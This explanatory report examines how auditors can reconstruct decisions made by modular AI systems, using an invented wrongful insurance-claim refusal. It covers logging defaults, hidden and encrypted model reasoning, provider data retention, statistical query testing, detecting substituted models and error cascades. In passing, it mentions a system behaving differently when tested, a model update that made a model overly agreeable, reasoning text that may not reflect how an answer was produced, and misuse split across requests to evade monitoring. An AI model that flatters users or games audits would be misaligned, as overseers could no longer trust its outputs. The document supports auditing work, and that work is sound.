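# Auditing modular AI systems whose components give outputs on demand but keep no record of their internal states

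## What is a modular AI system whose parts answer but keep no record?

A modular AI system consists of several components whose outputs feed one another. A component is any part that returns an output when other software calls it through an interface, such as a language model, a search engine over company documents, a fraud scorer or a calculator. Many chatbots, coding assistants and claims-processing systems are built this way, and different companies often run the different parts. The design does not require components to record how they produce their outputs, which becomes a problem when someone later has to find out why the system did what it did.

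Researchers often call such systems compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the name to a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research by Matei Zaharia and colleagues. The post said that better results were increasingly coming from systems of several parts rather than from a language model alone. This was because a language model by itself has no access to anything newer than its training data, sometimes produces fluent falsehoods, and can process only a limited amount of text at once. The most common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It also turns the user's question into a vector, then gives the model the question along with the few passages whose vectors are nearest to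 it.

Chen and colleagues write the whole system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components (each with its own function, parameters and output) and *D* the design that connects them. In a running system, an orchestrator handles much of *D*. It is the program or model that selects which component to call, when, and with what input.

The boundaries between components depend on who is looking. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service that appears to an outside auditor as one component, while staff with internal access see a model, some filters, a review queue and a customisation layer.

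### A refused claim

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen, and she claims $4,000 from her home insurer. Her policy covers burst pipes and excludes slow leaks, so the claim is valid. The insurer's orchestrator sends the scanned claim form and the plumber's invoice to a document reader, which returns a few fields (cause: water leak; amount: $4,000). It then calls a retriever, which returns three policy clauses, and an outside vendor's risk scorer, which returns 0.82. It puts some of this into a prompt for a language model, which drafts a letter refusing the claim on the ground that the damage came from a slow leak. The insurer sends the letter on Tuesday.

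The fields, the clauses, the number and the letter are outputs. Each component also computed something between its input and its output, and that is its internal state. The retriever, for instance, probably ranked every clause in the policy before it returned the top three. An insurer that wanted a record of Tuesday's run could keep any of four things:

- the outputs;
- the inputs with their context, meaning everything a component received. For the language model that is the full prompt, with its instructions, its settings and the clauses as the orchestrator pasted them in;
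- the reasoning text (or chain of thought), the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, and which may or may not match what actually produced that answer;
- the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes in its layers while it processes an input. Nobody can read these as they stand.

A full set of outputs often doesn't show what happened in a run, because a component's input can differ from the previous component's output. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a benchmark for locating failures in systems of several language-model agents, points out that without the inputs, a sequence of outputs gives only the order of events, not the information each component had when it acted. Suppose the retriever returned three clauses, including the one that covers burst pipes. The language model may have had that clause in its prompt and written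 a refusal anyway, or the orchestrator may have cut the clause to save space, so that the model never received it. An output-only trace (an ordered log of what each component returned in one run, and nothing else) would be the same in both cases.

It is less clear that an audit also needs the activations. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should examine actions that bear on policy, such as a tool call, a database query, an approval or a hand-off to another agent, rather than every hidden state of a model. That seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether a person approved the refusal, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know why "burst pipe" on the form became "water leak" in the reader's output.

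### Information hiding

Programmers were deliberately building parts that reveal little long before language models existed. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. The conventional design had one module per processing step, and the modules shared tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hid a design decision from the others behind an interface "chosen to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". Parnas called this criterion for dividing a program into modules information hiding.

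Suppose the programmers decide to stop holding every line in main memory, or to stop packing characters four to a machine word. In the flowchart design, either change requires edits to every module. With information hiding, only the line-storage module changes, because no other module's code depends on how it stores the lines. The alphabetiser could sort the whole list in advance or look for each item on demand, and Parnas designed it so that a user "could not detect when the alphabetization was actually done".

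This makes the alphabetiser easy to replace but hard to audit. If the calling program cannot tell when or how the work happened, neither can an auditor who arrives later with only the caller's side of the exchange. The insurer can swap one vendor's risk scorer for another's over a weekend because both take in a claim and return a number, but that also means the insurer has only the number to give an auditor.

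Still, a design decision hidden in Parnas's sense was recorded in the module's source code, where anyone with access could read it. According to a 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes, modularity would also make faults easier to find, since engineers could trace each error to a specific module.

That promise is weaker when the module is a trained model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained ones, such as a model's weights. A reader can work out what a script does from its contents, but inspection alone does not reveal what a trained model will do, because its behaviour lies in learned parameters that nobody wrote. Even if the insurer's engineers had the language model, they would find no line in it that turns leaks into refusals.

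Developers mostly lack access to the internal workings of the components they use. When a company sells machine learning as a ready-made service, the developer sends inputs and receives outputs but may not see how the service works. Neumann and Singh observe that each party can generally see and control only what it manages itself. The insurer cannot inspect the vendor's scorer, and the vendor never sees the letter. Openly published weights would help with one component, but Neumann and Singh point out that the wrappers and filters around an open model can stay closed.

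The same paper also questions whether the parts separate as cleanly as the word "modular" suggests. It borrows a comparison between a salad, whose ingredients can be picked out, and a blended soup, whose ingredients can't. For example, an accurate score of 0.82 and a sensible prompt that labels everything above 0.8 "high risk" can together lead the system to reject a valid claim. Errors were easier to trace in Parnas's indexing program. Each module could have an exact specification, so a wrong index meant that some module had violated its own. It is hard to write such a specification for "draft a fair decision from these clauses and this score".

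Information hiding also divides work among people, partly by design. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and linked information hiding to the way many people handle software modules before they become a product. The engineers consistently acknowledged possible harms but almost always saw dealing with them as the job of someone else in the supply chain. An engineer who thinks this way has little reason to build in record-keeping for strangers further down the chain.

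### Asking now, and knowing what happened then

On Wednesday the insurer still has query access to its components, meaning that it can send them inputs and see their outputs, but nothing more. It can put the same claim through the risk scorer again, but the new output is evidence about the scorer as it is on Wednesday.

The scorer that the insurer queries on Wednesday may differ from the one that ran on Tuesday. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a provider can unilaterally replace the model behind an interface. They cite a well-known test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public changelog and no older version to go back to. Operators also often update the document collections behind retrievers continuously, without changing the model, so the same search can return different clauses a day later. Even with the claim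 form, the insurer doesn't know what to send to the language model if it didn't keep the prompt that the orchestrator assembled on Tuesday.

One advantage of queries over records is that an auditor can test inputs nobody tried in the original run. An auditor can query the scorer with a different postcode to see whether it returns a lower number, which a log of Tuesday's run can't show if nobody tried another postcode that day. The auditor still needs a record to check whether the scorer returned 0.82 on Tuesday.

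### Logs, audits and accountability

A log is a record of events that software stores while it runs. Most production systems keep logs of some kind, but a system with logs is not necessarily ready for an audit.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *audit*, *audit log* and *audit trail* separately in its glossary of security terms. An audit is an independent examination of records and activities to check whether controls are adequate and whether people followed established policies. An audit log is little more than a chronological record of system activities. One definition of an audit trail requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction" of events from start to result, which a chronological log may not provide.

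Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes debugging logs from audit records by who reads them. Developers use debugging logs during an incident. The entries are loosely structured and exist only where a programmer chose to write them. An audit record is for someone who must establish what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps long afterwards and with access to only part of the evidence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes much the same distinction and sets retention, access and integrity requirements for audit records.

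One of Tallam's requirements is that the evidence distinguish a missing record from an event that never happened, which matters a great deal in the insurance case. Suppose Tuesday's log contains no entry for human approval. It may be that nobody approved the refusal, or that a claims handler approved it on a screen that writes nothing to the log. A developer can ask colleagues what happened. An auditor who has only the log cannot reach a verdict, and Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable", alongside "comply" and "violate".

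They also define three terms that people often use loosely. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system kept the rules and who must answer for a breach. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing and checking what happened. Their main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, follows almost directly from these definitions. In the everyday sense of accountability, an insurer might well have to answer for a wrongful refusal even if nobody ever learns which component went wrong. The claim is stronger when applied to the insurer's own repairs, because the insurer has to locate a fault before it can fix it.

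### What is left on Wednesday

The policyholder complains the next morning. If the insurer kept outputs and nothing else, this is what an auditor has to work with.

| Component | What survives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | "Cause: water leak; amount: $4,000" | Which pages of the scan it received |
| Retriever | Three clauses, one of which covers burst pipes | The search text, and the clauses that ranked lower |
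| Risk scorer | 0.82 | The data about the claimant that went in, and what raised the score |
| Language model | The refusal letter | The prompt and the reasoning text |
| Orchestrator | The order of the calls, if the outputs carry times | Anything it cut or reworded between calls |

The policyholder's own copy of the form reads "burst pipe" and the form reader's output reads "water leak", which suggests that the form reader caused the error but doesn't prove it. The orchestrator may also have passed the scan itself to the language model, in which case the prompt contained the right words and the fault lies in a later step. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes the general difficulty of attribution when logs hold the surface exchanges but not which information flowed into which step.

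If the insurer kept nothing, the auditor starts with the letter, the policyholder's copies of her form and invoice, and perhaps a line on the vendor's bill for one scoring call on Tuesday. The auditor can still query the components, but only in whatever version is now running. Nian and colleagues regard this kind of loss as normal in real deployments, because people copy outputs into emails, reports and ticketing systems that strip away the data about the run, and because no single company may have held the whole trace. The only account of the decision is then the letter's sentence about a gradual leak, which was written by a language model that is one of the components that may have been at fault.

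## What do components and protocols record by default?

What survives of Tuesday's run depends mostly on default settings in the insurer's own software and its suppliers' services, so the insurer's engineers may never have decided to keep so little. Suppose the language model behind the refusal letter is a reasoning model that the insurer rents from OpenAI, and the engineers installed a standard tracing library without changing its settings. The trace would record how long the call took and how much text passed through it, but not the text itself.

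### The insurer's own trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model. A span has a start time, an end time and labelled fields, and the linked spans of one run form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which fields a library should record for a model call by default and which only on request.

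Under the version current in April 2026, the span for the refusal letter would normally include the model the insurer requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the prompt and the response, and the reason the model stopped writing. It would contain neither the prompt nor the letter, because system instructions, input messages and output messages are all opt-in. The arguments and results of tool calls, the search text sent to a retriever and the list of documents it returns are also opt-in. The default span therefore records even less than an output-only trace, because it omits the outputs too. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from May 2026, confirms the default and shows the separate setting that users of the coding assistant Copilot must turn on to capture content.

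The reasons are practical. Prompts and responses are often large and often sensitive, so storing them can be expensive and can conflict with regulations. A company may also want its engineers to see performance data without seeing what customers wrote. OpenTelemetry therefore gives developers three options:

- Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
- Record them on the spans themselves. This suits systems with a manageable volume of data where privacy rules either don't apply or allow the storage, such as a system still in testing.
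- Store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access controls.

An auditor would probably prefer the last option for a system like the insurer's, but it was unfinished in the April version. That version had a to-do note in place of a common format for references, so an auditor might have to learn each company's own scheme.

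Opting in doesn't guarantee a full record either. Libraries may let users filter or shorten messages. For retrieved documents, the convention calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a trace could show that the retriever returned clause 14 with a score of 0.87 but not include the clause's text. If the insurer has since edited its policy, the identifier may point to different text.

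The default fields can still be useful. Suppose the span shows 1,900 input tokens, and the insurer has kept its prompt template and the text of the clauses. An auditor could rebuild the prompt with and without the burst-pipe clause and see which version has 1,900 tokens. The match would be good evidence of whether the orchestrator cut the clause, but OpenTelemetry only recommends recording the token count. The name of the model that answered could also reveal that the supplier had silently replaced the model, provided the supplier changed the name too.

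The conventions have changed since April, but recording inputs and outputs is still opt-in. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository so that they could develop on a separate schedule. Wang (2026), writing for the AI software vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository was still labeled "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. The conventions now cover more of what agents do, including planning steps. They also include an event that can carry inputs and outputs separately from the main trace, but that event is opt-in too, and not every programming language supports it. Wang points out that none of these spans reveals a model's private reasoning.

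### Reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot read

Even an engineer who switches on every logging option can record only what the provider sends back. In some calls to OpenAI's reasoning models, the response omits most of what the model wrote.

In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), a developer sends a 10-token request for a joke to o4-mini, a reasoning model from that year. The response contains a one-liner about atoms and a count of 148 output tokens. The developer sees only 20 of them, because the other 128 are hidden reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's current documentation, customers pay for the hidden tokens at the output rate.

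In place of the 128 tokens, the developer gets what OpenAI calls a reasoning item. In the joke example it holds an identifier and an empty space for a summary. The whole exchange works like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning text, and OpenAI withholds it. The customer learns only how long it was.
2. OpenAI supplies a summary of the reasoning if the customer asked for one in the request. By default there is no summary, and some customers have to verify their organisation before they can get one from the latest models.
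3. The model may need a tool before it can finish. The customer runs the tool and makes a second call with the result. If OpenAI is storing the conversation, the customer also sends the identifier, and OpenAI uses it to find the earlier reasoning and give it back to the model.
4. If OpenAI is storing nothing, it sends the customer the reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer returns the block with the next call. OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it to generate the next response and then discards it. Any new reasoning goes back to the customer in another encrypted block.

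In 2025 customers had to ask for the encrypted block. It is now the default whenever OpenAI stores nothing.

OpenAI recommends passing the reasoning back because it improves results. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects that a model must fix, the improvement was about 3% with the same prompt and setup, though OpenAI gives no margin of error. Hidden reasoning from one call therefore seems to change what the model does in the next. An auditor could have a log of the second call with every byte the insurer sent, including an influential passage that nobody at the insurer can read.

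The hidden reasoning in a model's input may be growing. Older models used reasoning only from the current turn of a conversation, but the GPT-5.6 models by default also use any available reasoning from earlier turns.

### What the encrypted block means for an audit

The block matters most under zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this contract term as a promise not to keep a customer's prompts or responses after processing a request. Insurers, banks and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this.

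OpenAI's documentation presents the block as a way to continue a task by sending it to a model in a later call, not as evidence. Its implications for an auditor are therefore inferred from how it works. Under zero data retention, the insurer has the block but can't decrypt it, and OpenAI, which can, has no copy. Neither company can read Tuesday's reasoning on its own, but they could presumably read it together if the insurer handed over the block and OpenAI still had the key.

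It would therefore make sense for the insurer to save the blocks anyway. They look like useless strings of characters, so an engineer might well delete them after the letter has gone out, which could destroy the only surviving copy of the reasoning.

An outside auditor who obtains a saved block would have to send it to OpenAI from the insurer's account, using a compatible model. OpenAI removes reasoning items when the organisation changes, or when the customer switches to a less capable model or a different model family. OpenAI does this partly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the first.

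From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes a reasoning item if the customer has edited anything before it. Suppose an auditor changes the document reader's output from "water leak" to "burst pipe" in the saved history and resends it to see whether the letter changes. The model won't receive the reasoning that originally came after the edited output. That may not spoil the test, because the old reasoning was about a water leak, but the auditor can't change one fact and hold the later reasoning fixed. The response can at least show that OpenAI removed something, and why.

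A summary is much easier to use because people can read it, but the insurer has to request it at the time of the original call, and it leaves things out. A separate problem is that even the full reasoning text may not match what produced the answer.

Anthropic and Google had similar arrangements, according to their 2025 documentation. Both gave customers readable summaries of a model's thinking, along with encrypted data to return in later calls.

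Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model can run on an insurer's own machines, because its developer publishes the weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, the company's open-weight family, gives the operator the raw reasoning text. OpenAI advises operators not to show this text to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions. The advice doesn't rule out storing the text for an auditor, but the operator has to set up the storage. An insurer with its own copy of the model could also save activations, which customers of a hosted model can't do through the calls described above.

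### How long a provider keeps its copy

An insurer that recorded nothing might hope that its supplier did. For a hosted model that is often true, but not for long.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. The Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for reasoning models, also normally stores response data for at least 30 days so that a customer can continue an earlier exchange. Some other services keep their contents until the customer deletes them. If the insurer left the defaults alone, a policyholder who complains on Wednesday is well within the retention period, but one who complains two months later has probably missed it.

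Whether the insurer can use a record depends on its purpose as well as its age. The insurer can refer to a stored response by its identifier, but OpenAI keeps the abuse logs to enforce its own rules and might not provide them for a dispute with a policyholder.

Anthropic has the opposite default, except for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep prompts or outputs from its programming interface unless a feature needs storage or the customer uses a "Covered Model". Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, all of which are subject to at least 30 days' retention. If an insurer moved from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2, Anthropic would therefore keep a temporary copy of the insurer's calls. If the insurer used Claude through Amazon's or Google's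 cloud service, the copy would stay in that company's environment instead.

Anthropic adopted the rule to catch misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look harmless, and a system that examines one request at a time may miss the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected customers to dislike the change and thought it might hurt the business, but considered it essential for security.

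OpenAI had the same concern about misuse spread over several requests, but it responded with Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed in August 2026. The system runs automated checks over related exchanges while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of problem. An alternative version stores the content with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer holds. Anthropic has announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In the meantime, it offers some customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models.

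This could help auditors, although neither company designed it for them. OpenAI requires customers who combine zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to set up their own storage. An insurer that might once have kept nothing would then have to keep some content where its own staff can reach it. That content might be gone by the time a policyholder complains, depending on how long the insurer has to keep it.

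Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some of its features store data regardless of the contract. It can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. An auditor might therefore learn that a classifier examined a prompt but be unable to find the prompt.

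Activations are kept for the shortest time. Providers cache key/value tensors, some of the numbers a model computes as it reads, to avoid repeating work when many prompts begin with the same text. OpenAI may store these in encrypted form on its processing machines for up to 24 hours, even under zero data retention. Anthropic holds its cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires. Customers see only a count of cached tokens, which is of almost no use to an auditor.

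### Agents and tools that other companies run

The insurer's contract with OpenAI covers only one component. The risk scorer belongs to another vendor, and two widely used protocols standardise how software connects to such components.

Google launched Agent2Agent in 2025 as an open protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other work. Its specification includes a principle called opaque execution, under which agents cooperate based on their declared abilities and the information they exchange, without having to share their internal thoughts, their plans or how their tools work. If the vendor offered its risk scorer this way, the insurer would send it a task, perhaps receive status updates, and get back a score of 0.82.

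This is Parnas's information hiding applied between companies, where it also protects the vendor's methods from competitors. The principle allows the vendor to keep a detailed log but gives the insurer no right to see it. The insurer will probably have to negotiate access in the contract.

The insurer can still record its own side of the exchange. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the name, identifier, description and version of the agent that a system calls, when available. The version would help an auditor tell whether the same scorer ran on Tuesday and Wednesday. Recording the messages between the two sides is again opt-in.

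The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data sources. The insurer's software sends a tool's name and arguments to a server, and the server returns a result. Both sides could log this exchange, but the call can succeed even if neither does.

To make the call traceable, the insurer's software attaches a shared identifier, called trace context, to the request, and the tool's operator can write the same identifier into its own log. Someone with both logs can then match the two halves of the call. Wang says OpenTelemetry now has conventions for this, with separate spans for the client and the server, but warns that not every implementation produces them. Using the identifier doesn't require the other company to share its log, and it adds no information about how the tool reached its result.

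Data retention can also change at this boundary. OpenAI warns that these servers are third-party services with their own retention policies, and Anthropic's zero data retention does not cover its connector for the protocol. A customer's address might therefore disappear from the model provider's systems within seconds but remain in a tool vendor's database for years. The vendor's copy would be bad for the customer's privacy, but it might be the only one left for an auditor.

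### Who holds what

The table covers the single call that produced the refusal letter. It compares an OpenAI model used through the Responses API with an open-weight model run on the insurer's own machines, assuming no exception for flagged content applies.

| | OpenAI model, default settings | OpenAI model, zero data retention | Open-weight model run by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | OpenAI, usually for about 30 days; the insurer if it saves them | The insurer, if it saves them | The insurer, if it saves them |
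| Inputs with their context | OpenAI may have the prompt in its abuse logs for up to 30 days; the insurer if it opts in | The insurer, if it opts in | The insurer, if it opts in |
| Reasoning text | OpenAI, for as long as it stores the response; the insurer gets an identifier and can request a summary | Nobody in readable form; the insurer can save the encrypted block and request a summary | The insurer, if it saves it |
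| Activations | OpenAI may cache some for up to 24 hours; the insurer has none | OpenAI may cache some for up to 24 hours; the insurer has none | Nobody, unless the insurer's engineers save them |

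## What can an auditor learn from queries alone?

An auditor can send new claims through the insurer's system and read the resulting letters even without a record of Tuesday's run. These letters can show how often the system refuses valid claims, whether it treats some policyholders worse than others, and whether a particular kind of mistake happens at all. They are weaker evidence of why a mistake happens, and re-running the disputed claim raises separate problems.

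### Rates, differences and single failures

Suppose the auditor writes 500 valid burst-pipe claims and the system refuses 40 of them. The refusal rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 11%. This estimate applies to claims like the ones the auditor wrote. If the test claims were all typed and the insurer's customers mostly send photographs of handwriting, the refusal rate for real claims could be quite different.

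Changing only the postcode on a claim can reveal unequal treatment. If the risk scorer always returns the same number for the same input, one pair of claims with different scores proves that the postcode matters for that claim. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the auditor has to send each version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. Comparing two groups of real claims takes even more data. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 12% needs about 3,800 claims from each group.

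The auditor also has to decide which difference counts as a breach. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate in each group. More queries wouldn't have settled the argument, because the two sides used different definitions of fairness.

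It is much easier to prove that a failure can happen than that it can't. One wrongful refusal of a plainly valid claim proves, without any statistics, that such refusals can happen. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

### How many queries are enough?

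With some assumptions, an auditor can at least work out how rare a failure has to be to escape notice. Suppose the system fails on a fraction *p* of claims, and the auditor draws *n* claims independently from the same population. Each claim passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability can be no more than 5%:

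(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p*, the auditor needs about 3/*p* queries, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The auditor needs 299 queries for a failure on one claim in 100, and about 30,000 for a failure on one in 10,000.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate for a given number of queries. If the auditor sends 1,000 claims and sees no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, at the same level of confidence. But an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year could still be wrongly refusing up to 600 of them.

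Thirty thousand queries may not cost much, but a person or a program has to recognise the failure among the resulting letters. A letter refusing a claim because of a slow leak looks fine to a reader who doesn't know that the pipe burst. The auditor should therefore write claims whose right answers are known in advance. Even then, if the reviewers miss half of the failures, the number of queries needed doubles to 60,000.

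The claims also have to be independent. Sending one claim 30,000 times mostly tests that claim, and 30,000 light rewordings of it aren't much better.

### Failures outside the sample

The bigger assumption is that the auditor draws test inputs from the right population. Suppose the document reader turns "burst pipe" into "water leak" only when the form is a photograph with a shadow across one line. If every test claim is a clean file, this error will never appear, however many queries the auditor runs. Casper and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are relevant, and such testing has proved unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss.

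An auditor who suspects a particular weakness is more likely to find a failure by testing for it deliberately, for example by sending only bad photographs. Such a sample is a poor basis for estimating how common the failure is, because it doesn't resemble the insurer's ordinary claims.

Ordinary claims also change. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the data reaching a deployed system can shift and that users adapt to its outputs, so they want auditing to be continuous. They treat it as a statistical problem of estimating the risk that a system is violating a stated constraint. For the insurer, this could mean sending a few hundred test claims every week. An audited party may also answer an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of manipulated testing.

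### Which system answered?

Since suppliers can change components without notice, the auditor also has to establish which system a refusal rate describes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a finding "bound" if a later reader can use the system's name to recover the exact configuration it describes. The configuration includes the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and serving software. An unbound finding may be true of some system, but nobody can identify that system from the finding.

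In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

Some providers label each response to show which configuration produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis studied the most detailed of these labels, OpenAI's "system fingerprint", using 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names consistently identified a single configuration, not even the dated snapshots, which customers choose because they expect them to stay fixed. A change of serving software could presumably produce a new fingerprint without noticeably changing the answers, but an auditor who sees a new fingerprint can't easily find out what else changed.

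Auditors can also look for changes in a model's outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with "border inputs", which are prompts where the model is almost evenly split between possible next words. Even a tiny change to the model can tip the balance, so the method repeats these prompts and compares the outputs over time. The paper reports detecting subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of other query-only methods. However, an auditor who starts after an incident has no earlier outputs to compare with.

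### Testing for a substituted model

A provider may also be serving a different model from the one it advertises, perhaps to cut running costs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and finds that tests for it are stronger when the provider reveals the probabilities the model gave to its words, but many providers return only text.

One text-only method, Model Equality Testing, checks whether responses from the suspect service and a trusted copy of the model could come from the same distribution. According to *AgentProv* (2026), it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that is better than Model Equality Testing at detecting a quantized copy (the same model stored with less precise numbers).

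A flag doesn't prove dishonesty. An honest provider may use a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is), penalise repetition or add its own system prompt, usually without telling anyone. Each of these changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to tolerate such differences:

1. The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned response is to that copy, compared with the surprise expected from the copy's own writing. The result is a score in standard deviations.
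2. The auditor picks the single temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero overall. This absorbs most honest differences, because they tend to shift every response together.
3. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, the service fails.

On 26 services that appeared honest, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. Providers that sent only 10% of requests to a substitute were harder to catch. With 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents, the test caught at least 69% of such cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting. In the main short-response comparison, the two older methods caught none once their thresholds allowed for the same variation in honest services.

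In one of the remaining combinations, the substitute was an older release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. The test caught none of the 10% substitutions there and only 7% of the 25% ones. Substitutes from other model families were much easier to catch.

*API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the advertised model, so an insurer could use the test on gpt-oss rented from a hosting company but not on GPT-6.2 rented from OpenAI. The risk scorer is harder still to test, because it returns only a number, such as 0.82. *AgentProv* raises a similar problem with agents whose providers return only a structured action, such as a tool call. All these tests use a batch of responses, so even a clear failure wouldn't prove that a substitute model wrote the policyholder's letter.

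### Why component results do not add up

So far the auditor has mostly treated the insurer's system as a single thing, but each supplier probably tests its own part. Suppose the document reader, the retriever, the risk scorer and the language model are each right on 98% of their test inputs. If their errors are independent and all four have to be right, the system is right on 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of claims. It gets about eight claims in 100 wrong, even though each supplier found an error rate of only 2%.

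Errors are often correlated, because the same messy claim can cause errors in several components. In this simple chain, correlation improves accuracy. The system is right 98% of the time if all four components fail on exactly the same claims, but 92% of the time if their failures never coincide. Its accuracy can't fall below 92% as long as each component is still right 98% of the time inside the system and a letter is right whenever all four components are.

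Correlated errors make a component less effective at catching another's mistakes. Suppose the insurer adds a second language model that checks the letters and misses 2% of errors. If its misses are independent of the first model's errors, 4 wrong letters in 10,000 get through. If it tends to miss the same kinds of errors that the first model makes, as many as 200 could. An insurer that uses one model for both jobs should probably expect a number closer to 200.

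The 98% figure may not hold inside the system. Orchestrators often call a component only under certain conditions, so its inputs may be harder than those it was tested on. For example, suppose the language model is right on 99% of easy claims and 89% of hard ones. If 90% of the claims in its supplier's test set were easy, it would score 98% overall. But if the insurer uses a fixed template for easy claims and sends only hard ones to the model, the model is right on 89% of the claims it receives. Even if the other three components stay at 98%, the chain is right on only about 84% of those claims.

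Feedback can carry an error from one claim to the next. If the system records each refusal in the policyholder's file and the risk scorer reads that file, one wrongful refusal can raise the score on the next claim. An auditor who invents new policyholders for every test will never see this, because none of them has a history. Loops also add steps at which the system can make mistakes. An agent that must get 50 steps in a row right, with a 98% chance at each step, succeeds only 36% of the time unless it can notice and repair its own mistakes.

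Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for how effects build up as one component's output becomes another's input. Components can amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects. Their main example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types that they are overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model writes a therapeutic reply to match, and the employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal case with a report on file.

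Each component may have done its own job reasonably well, as with the accurate risk score and the sensible prompt that together led to the rejection of a valid claim. Separate tests could miss the problem, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to test combinations as well as parts. They give an illustrative example but don't measure how often cascades cause harm, so the size of the problem in real systems remains unclear.

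An auditor who sends claims through the whole system can count the wrong letters directly and doesn't need the multiplication. But Neumann and Singh point out that the auditor then sees the outcome without learning how it came about. Finding the component that caused a particular failure requires other methods.

### Is query access enough?

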